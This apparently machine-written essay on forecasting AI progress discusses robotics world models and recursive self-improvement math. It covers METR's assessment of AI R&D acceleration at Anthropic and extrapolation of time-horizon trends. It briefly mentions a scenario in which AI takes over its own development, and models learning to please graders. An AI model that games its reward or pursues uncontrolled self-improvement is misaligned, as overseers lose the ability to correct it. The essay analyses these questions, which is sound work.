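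Some of these discoveries might have come soon without AI. Martin Hairer told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Clay problem to be solved. Alessandro Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI, although it is unfinished and has gaps. People also chose the problems and, in Alpöge's case, the approach. But the Riemann proof depends on steps that its human author could not have supplied, so it is hard to describe Claude as only a faster assistant.

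It is less certain that this ability will carry over to other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that it does not extend far beyond mathematics and code. A claim about a drug or an alloy needs experiments, which cost money and take time, and no program can certify the conclusion. *Kosmos* (2025), by Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, describes an AI system that reads papers and analyses data for up to twelve hours. Scientists judged 79% of a sample of its statements accurate, but only 58% of those that drew the findings together. A later model would probably do better, but its users would still be unable to tell which statements were wrong without checking them.

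In science, the first convincing sign would be independent laboratories confirming a series of predictions on questions that an AI system chose. In mathematics, it would be people building on an AI system's concepts in their own work. NPR found little of that in September, when mathematicians said the Navier–Stokes paper had so far taught them almost nothing.

### Models of the physical world and capable robots

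Many recent robots use a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers train it partly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, which are slow and expensive to collect. The internet has enormous amounts of text but hardly any records of motor commands.

A world model could reduce that need, because it learns from ordinary video to predict what will happen next. A robot can then use the model to predict the results of possible actions before it moves. *Genie 3*, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move around in for a few minutes. Robots could also practice in such scenes if the physics is accurate enough.

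The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that this requires a different architecture from today's language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a system should not try to predict every pixel, since details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each image into a compact description and predicts the next description:

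error = distance(P(E(x), a), E(y))

E makes the descriptions, x is the scene now, a is the robot's action, P is the predictor and y is the scene afterwards. Training reduces the error, but it needs a safeguard because the error could also fall to zero if E gave every scene the same description. To plan, the robot searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a description of its goal.

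Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. They used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a rival model that predicted full images. The tasks were short, and for picking and placing, the researchers also gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps.

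Robots built on language models have done well too, so the physical wave may not need LeCun's architecture. The company Physical Intelligence tested its *π0.5* model (2025) on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. In a later paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), the company let a model improve from its own practice and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robot then got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often.

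LeCun has also argued in talks that language models cannot be reliable over long outputs, because the small chance of error at each token compounds. A 17-million-line proof with no invalid step shows that errors need not compound when a model can check its work and try again. The proof also gives some support to Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, who proposed in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) combining neural networks with symbolic systems of rules, as Claude was combined with Lean. LeCun's argument about physical understanding is harder to dismiss, because a robot cannot undo a mistake such as dropping a glass.

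New architectures could also matter outside robotics. Google's *Titans* (2025) adds a memory module that keeps learning while the model processes input, so similar architectures might help models learn after deployment.

We could recognize a robot wave when robots do varied chores for hours in unfamiliar homes or factories with no remote operator. Developers would need to publish the failure rate over all attempts, because a video of one success is very weak evidence of reliability.

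### Which candidates could arrive together

Groups of agents are already used for discovery in mathematics, where Lean can pick out the one correct proof from thousands of incorrect ones. In other sciences, progress in both agent groups and discovery depends on better ways to judge results. These could come from reinforcement learning on hard-to-check work, which would improve agents' judgement, or from robots that run experiments quickly enough to test many ideas.

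Lasting memory and hard-to-check rewards also depend on each other. An office assistant that learns on the job would learn mainly from its users' reactions. These are an imperfect measure of its work, so a method that overfits to them could make the assistant worse every week. Memory would also help groups of agents, because new agents would not have to read everything the others had already learned. Useful robots can come before lasting memory, but it would help them adapt much more easily to a particular house or factory.

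Better training on hard-to-check work would probably change more office jobs than any other candidate, though the evidence for it is weaker than for groups and mathematical discovery. Those two have the best results, but they may belong to the current wave of reasoning models and agents rather than to a new one. AI systems that do AI research could speed up all five.

| Candidate | Evidence so far | Remaining obstacle | Research | Office work | Physical work |
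|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | Small experiments with facts | Forgetting; testing a model that changes | Moderate: agents keep a project's history | Large: assistants learn one employer's work | Moderate: robots adapt to one site |
| Reinforcement learning on hard-to-check work | Gains on medical answers and written proofs | Models learn to please the grader | Large outside mathematics | Large: planning, advice and management | Small directly |
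| Large groups of agents | Strong in mathematics, mixed elsewhere | Choosing the right result; cost | Large where checking is cheap | Moderate: work that divides easily | Small |
| Original discovery | Formally checked proofs of famous problems | Slow experiments; results people cannot explain | Very large in mathematics, uncertain elsewhere | Small directly | Delayed, through new materials and machines |
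| World models and robots | Short tasks and some household chores | Scarce data; reliability | Moderate: automated laboratories | Small | Large |

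## Automated AI research as a candidate

All five candidates need more research, for example into how to stop a model forgetting or how to grade a business plan. If AI systems could do that work, they might make every candidate arrive sooner and find methods that nobody has listed. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test better AI systems, could therefore determine how quickly the others arrive. Its effect would be weakest on robots and laboratory science, where progress also depends on slow physical trials.

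The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The usual term now is recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term strictly, to mean that an AI system develops its own successor without human intervention. No company has publicly demonstrated that. But AI tools that only assist human researchers can also speed up progress, which in turn gives the researchers better tools. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback is.

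### The feedback model

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of software, measured for instance by how much useful work a model gets out of a chip, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". λ describes how much extra research helps, and it is usually below 1 because added researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more each improvement slows later ones.

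While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises in step with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, so progress accelerates by itself when r is above 1. Suppose that β is 1 and that software first doubles in 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

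| r | First doubling | Second | Third | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 95 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 46 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 23 months |

With r at 1.2, the loop sustains itself, but the doubling time takes nearly four years to halve. With r at 2, all five doublings fit into less than two years. A modest difference in r can therefore make the difference between a slow acceleration and an explosion. In the model, doubling times keep shrinking towards zero whenever r is above 1. No real technology can do that, so r must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits.

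### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast software has improved. If effort doubled every ten months and software every eight, r would be 10/8, or 1.25. Both rates are hard to measure, and a small error in either can change whether the estimate is above or below 1.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho survey the methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The estimate of r is about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well recorded. Estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, are above 1 but have wide margins of error. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI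 progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities depend heavily on Davidson and Houlden's judgement, because their range for r includes values at which the feedback loop dies out and values at which it keeps accelerating.

### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to the model is that research also needs compute for experiments. A researcher often finds out whether an idea works only by training a model with it, and better software cannot manufacture the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

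software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour can be human or artificial, and compute means the compute used for research and development (R&D). If compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

The same limit weakens the feedback loop, because AI researchers add labour but not compute. In the feedback model, λ falls to 0.55λ, and r falls in proportion. If an r of 1.2 described labour and compute growing together, it would drop to 0.66 with compute fixed, and progress would slow down. The original r would have to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself.

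Greenblatt's formula may even be too optimistic, since it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with data from four AI developers. Labour was a good substitute for compute in one version of their analysis, but hardly a substitute at all in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data cover too few companies to show which version is right.

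There are good replies to the objection. Skilled researchers choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before expensive runs and stop bad runs early. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. But some methods show their benefits only in large models, so small tests can miss them. Limited compute probably slows the feedback loop a good deal, but nobody has shown that it prevents one. Companies also keep buying chips, so fixed compute would be a tighter limit than any they currently face.

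### What the laboratories measure

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges and that a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that writing code is only one stage of the work, as it is for the developers on GitHub.

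Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much a model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, around the time it filed to go public.

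Tests like these are becoming less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, which lowered its confidence in its own assessment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a similar difficulty with METR's tests of public models.

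A broader measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic put Claude's share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. A rising share has little effect at first. If AI did a fraction f of the work without taking any human time, and people spent the time they saved on the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The factor is 1.35 at 26%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Supervision takes time, so the actual factor at 26% is below 1.35.

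Staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model in October rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company as a whole. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

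METR had reason to be careful with self-reports. In an experiment in early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still judge their own speed just as poorly.

A more careful question can at least make the answers comparable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes comparing AI assistance with extra working time. By this measure, a fourfold acceleration means the company gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing that much.

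The available figures for OpenAI look less dramatic. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), judges that its models' results on real research tasks are flat. This makes it less likely that the whole industry had entered a strong feedback loop by September, though it doesn't rule out an acceleration at Anthropic.

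### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and what might prevent further acceleration.

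METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, equivalent to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. This result depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae notes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

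| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports both the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the estimate of 1.4. The lower figure for all developers matters because METR accepts that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. Part of the speed-up would then come from Anthropic catching up with other developers, and that part could not last long once it had caught up.

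The change is smaller among public models alone, where the record on Epoch's index is rising only slightly faster than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make it hard to describe Anthropic's progress that way, but outsiders cannot test them.

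The AECI also favours work that is easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure what the speed-up means for broader work. But it also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

#### How much came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. It inferred this figure, since there is no way to observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR considered other causes and is confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It also compared the speed-up with employee interviews and surveys, which were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The figure is a judgement based on mixed evidence, and METR's team disagreed about some of it.

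The percentage is easier to interpret as a rate. A speed-up of 1.9 adds 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4 for METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic. In August the company reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace. In September it still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and thezvi reports that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR's central estimate of 1.7 from AI alone is also below 2. METR and Anthropic disagree more about August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall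 understates" the acceleration at that time.

The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety rules impose conditions when AI research speeds up enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

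Tadepalli makes the strongest criticism of the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could also have spent more compute on experiments, and would have had good reason to, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. He calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

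Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute without AI assistance, so AI could still be the original cause of the speed-up. But whether the speed-up came directly from AI assistance or from the extra compute matters to a forecaster, because a speed-up that needs ever more compute will weaken if the company can no longer buy it. Tadepalli thinks this reliance on compute also strengthens the case for regulations that limit R&D compute.

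His explanation also makes METR's result more plausible. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from labour alone requires about 2.7 times as much research labour. If half of the earlier progress came from growing training compute, which did not accelerate, software progress must have sped up 2.4-fold, requiring about five times the labour. This is more than Greenblatt believed Anthropic was getting from Mythos. Newer models may be more helpful, but if R&D compute rose, labour need not have contributed so much.

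#### Redactions and bottlenecks

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that cuts were made and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's data requests.

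Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

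METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the objection that experiments need compute. But METR is not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed compute for experiments. Many forecasters nevertheless expected faster progress after reading the report.

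METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and fast progress might appeal to investors. But if METR is right, Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

### "Twice as fast" and a self-sustaining loop

AI research becomes a self-sustaining loop if the rate of progress keeps rising because each improvement in AI contributes enough to the next, without faster growth in staff or compute. A doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress, even if AI caused all of it, would not show that the company has entered such a loop.

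In the feedback model, AI tools can speed up software progress without raising its long-run growth rate. Suppose that software doubles every 12 months because research effort is growing steadily, and that β is again 1. New AI tools then double the pace of progress but do not improve further. Because software improves faster, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and progress slows. After a year, progress is only 1.33 times as fast as before the tools, and after two years 1.14 times. In the long run, software stays about one doubling, or 12 months, ahead of its old path and grows at the old rate.

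A loop can also begin without a dramatic change. With r at 1.2, the second doubling in the earlier example took 10.4 months instead of 12, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in benchmark scores. A forecaster who waits for the pace of progress to double might therefore recognise a real loop years late.

Anthropic's tools are still improving, so its case lies between the one-off gain and the full loop. Its staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that independent contributions will soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary of the report, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. As long as that is true, the speed of human work limits how fast the feedback loop can run.

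To detect a loop, METR or another evaluator would need to repeat the measurement several times. If the pace rises again with each generation of models, while staff and R&D compute grow no faster than before, r is probably above 1. If the pace rises only when the company adds more compute, Tadepalli's account is more likely. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. But the published index result compares only two periods, before and after October 2025.

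## Extending a trend to a date

A forecaster with repeated measurements of AI capability can estimate when it will reach some level by assuming that the trend will continue. This method, called extrapolation, requires no theory of what drives progress, so it is quick to do and easy to check. But forecasters who use it get no warning when the causes of the trend change.

### The procedure

The forecaster starts by choosing a series, meaning one measure taken under the same conditions for every model. If the forecast is about the best systems, the series should include only models that set a record when they came out, because the cheaper models released alongside them would lower the trend line. The forecaster must also decide whether to count unreleased models.

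The forecast date also depends on the period used to fit the trend. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time for the time horizon is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A long period contains more data and averages over several changes of method. A short one describes current methods better, but one or two unusual models can skew the trend. The trend may also overstate later growth if it is fitted to models whose horizons were crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

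The forecaster then needs to choose a curve to extend. An index such as the ECI has risen in roughly straight lines, while time horizons have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Past data often fit more than one curve. Ge and colleagues, for example, fitted METR's measurements with S-curves that soon level off.

Finally, the milestone has to be in the same units as the series. For a measure that doubles at a constant rate,

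wait = d × log₂(M / h)

where d is the doubling time, h is the starting value and M is the milestone. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. The result is a single date, and the forecaster has to widen it into a range by varying each of the choices.

### A worked example: one working month

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A working month, or 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.4 times for an AI model to reach it. That would happen in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in about May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in January 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

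The four-month rate is the best central choice because most recent estimates are close to it. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos Preview gives the same date. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, which would grow to 167 hours by May 2027 at this rate.

But the starting value is very uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. At four months per doubling, the wait is about 17 months starting from the bottom of that interval and about 6 months starting from the top.

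| Doubling time | Starting from 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| 4 months | August 2027 | May 2027 | September 2026 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | January 2028 | January 2027 |

Two of these dates had passed by December 2026. That doesn't show they were wrong, because METR's suite had no tasks long enough to detect a one-month horizon.

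The two uncertainties matter about equally for this milestone. Changing the doubling time moves the date by twelve months, and changing the start moves it by eleven. The doubling time matters more for a more distant milestone, because an error in it is repeated at every doubling. For example, a working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away from 16 hours. The date is November 2027 at 89 days per doubling and December 2029 at 196 days, a gap of two years. With a four-month doubling time, changing the start still moves the date by only eleven months, because an error in the starting value counts once.

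Most of the disagreement about the doubling time is about which period to fit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines another possible source of error, the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Some of these times are averages of very few attempts, and others are estimates for tasks that no person completed. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

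At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by nearly five months, while a 10% change in the doubling time shifts it by about six weeks. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because METR would then understate how long those tasks take an average professional. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

To turn the two main uncertainties into one range, a forecaster can treat them as independent and add their squares:

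σ² ≈ (n × σ_d)² + (d × σ_n)²

Here n is the number of doublings, and σ_d and σ_n are the standard deviations of the doubling time d and of n. METR's interval spans 2.7 doublings. If it is a 95% interval, which is about four standard deviations wide, σ_n is 0.69. If d is 122 days and σ_d is 30 days, which is a judgement, then σ is about 132 days. Two standard deviations either side of the central date give a range from August 2026 to January 2028. This range assumes that progress stays exponential, and it should be wider to allow for the possibility that it doesn't.

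Requiring a higher success rate makes the date considerably later. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Reaching a working month would take another 5.4 doublings, which at one doubling every four months gives a date around the start of 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had judged 80% reliability on one-month tasks unlikely by then, but a simple extrapolation now puts the chance at about even.

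#### The same milestone from an index

An index provides a partial check on these dates. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They converted scores into time horizons with a formula fitted to METR's measurements:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the model's score. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. If C rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months.

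A horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a score of 3.74. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, so at 0.55 units a year the best models would reach 3.74 around the end of July 2027. The faster and slower ends of the interval give March 2027 and January 2028. These dates are close to those from METR's own trend, but some agreement is expected because the conversion from horizon to score also used METR's data.

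Ho and colleagues projected their trend to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula turns a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks if a week has 168 hours but 48 weeks if it has 40. Since 11 is closer to 17, the projection seems to count weeks of round-the-clock work. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would greatly underestimate the capability it describes.

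### Looking for a break in trend

All these projections assume that the rate of progress will stay the same. To find out whether it has changed before, a forecaster can fit two straight lines that meet at a date t₀:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The score rises by b per year before t₀ and by b + c per year afterwards. A computer tries many values of t₀ and keeps the one that gives the smallest errors. Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so the two-line model should be judged by whether it predicts later scores better.

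Epoch AI fitted lines of this kind to the record on its Capabilities Index, using data up to December 2025. The best-fitting date for the break was April 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points per year before the break and about 15.5 after it, roughly 90% faster. The exact month is uncertain because part of the change may be the jump to reasoning models that September.

Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in a similar way. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, fitted to models from 2019 onwards, was seven months, and recent estimates are around four. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 8.3 points a year implies a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year implies one every 3.9 months.

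#### A forecast from September 2024

A back-test shows how large an error a forecaster makes by missing a break in the trend. The forecaster makes a forecast using only the models available at some past date, then compares it with what happened. The scores in Ho and colleagues' paper allow such a test for early September 2024, just before o1-preview came out.

At that time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record, with a score of 1.81 in June 2024. GPT-4 had scored 1.60 in March 2023, so the record had risen by 0.17 units a year. Extending that line to August 2025 gives a score of 2.00, which the conversion formula translates to a horizon of about 16 minutes. GPT-5 actually scored 2.65, and METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The forecast score was 0.65 units too low, equal to almost four years of progress at the old rate.

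The test is slightly artificial, because Ho and colleagues calculated the scores later, with more results than anyone had in 2024. Starting at GPT-4, an outlier, also makes the line flatter. But a forecaster in 2024 could easily have made the same mistake, and the usual margin of error around a straight line would not have been a good guide to the risk of a new method.

#### Why a break looks like noise at first

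After a break in the trend, the new line separates gradually from the old one, by about 7 points a year at Epoch's rates. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview extended about 3.5 points either side of its score, so the lines take about six months to separate by that much.

Measuring the new slope takes even longer. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, about what Epoch's interval implies. Three evenly spaced records over six months give the slope with a standard error of 5.7 points a year, nearly as large as the change itself. Six records over a year reduce that error to 2.4 points a year, small enough to show the change clearly.

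Irregular releases make the problem worse. The line steepens if two companies happen to launch strong models in the same month, and it flattens if everyone is waiting for a large training run to finish. A forecaster who searches for a break in the trend after noticing a steep stretch will usually find one, because the search selects the date that makes the contrast largest.

Anthropic's recent acceleration raises the same problem, because the evidence for a lasting change of pace comes mainly from unreleased models. The size of the change surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Until more models fit the new rate, it makes sense to calculate dates under both the old rate and the new one.

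### From a measure to a milestone

People usually want to know when AI will be able to do a particular job, not when it will reach a horizon of 167 hours, so a forecaster has to decide what score on the measure corresponds to that ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has documented this step in unusual detail. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development.

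AI Futures Project originally built its model around the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That definition doesn't include a time horizon. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The update used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

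In a simple extrapolation, this judgement moves the date by six months. The 80% horizon was 4 hours in March 2026. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working year after nine doublings, in spring 2029. Requiring three years of work instead adds 1.6 doublings, which moves the date to autumn 2029. Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's median, partly because in the group's model, AI speeds up its own development.

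The group has since become less confident in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list two serious weaknesses of the method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how strongly the trend will bend upwards, and that disagreement alone can produce vastly different dates.

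The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate the distance to an automated coder, using revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, the authors' favourite, is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that the part of it above 1 grows exponentially:

U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

U₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, 3, 5 and 9 after one, two, three and four doublings. Uplift is closer to the job in question than a time horizon is, but someone still has to decide what uplift is equivalent to replacing the engineers, and reported uplift is hard to trust. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author chooses their own weights for the three methods, and the dates assume that companies progress as fast as they technically can.

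#### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts much more than any of these refinements did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

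The update mainly concerns a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, every author thought it would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

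The new dates can't be compared directly with April's because the milestones differ. An automated coder only has to write software, while an automated researcher also needs "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. A 2027 date for the harder milestone is therefore a bigger change than the same date would be for the automated coder.

| Method in the November update | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
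|---|---|
| Research taste, continued at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

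These results are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The authors got the February date by discarding nearly all the runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present, and the few runs that remain may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates became later. They say their analysis of what went wrong is preliminary and the quickly published update may contain errors.

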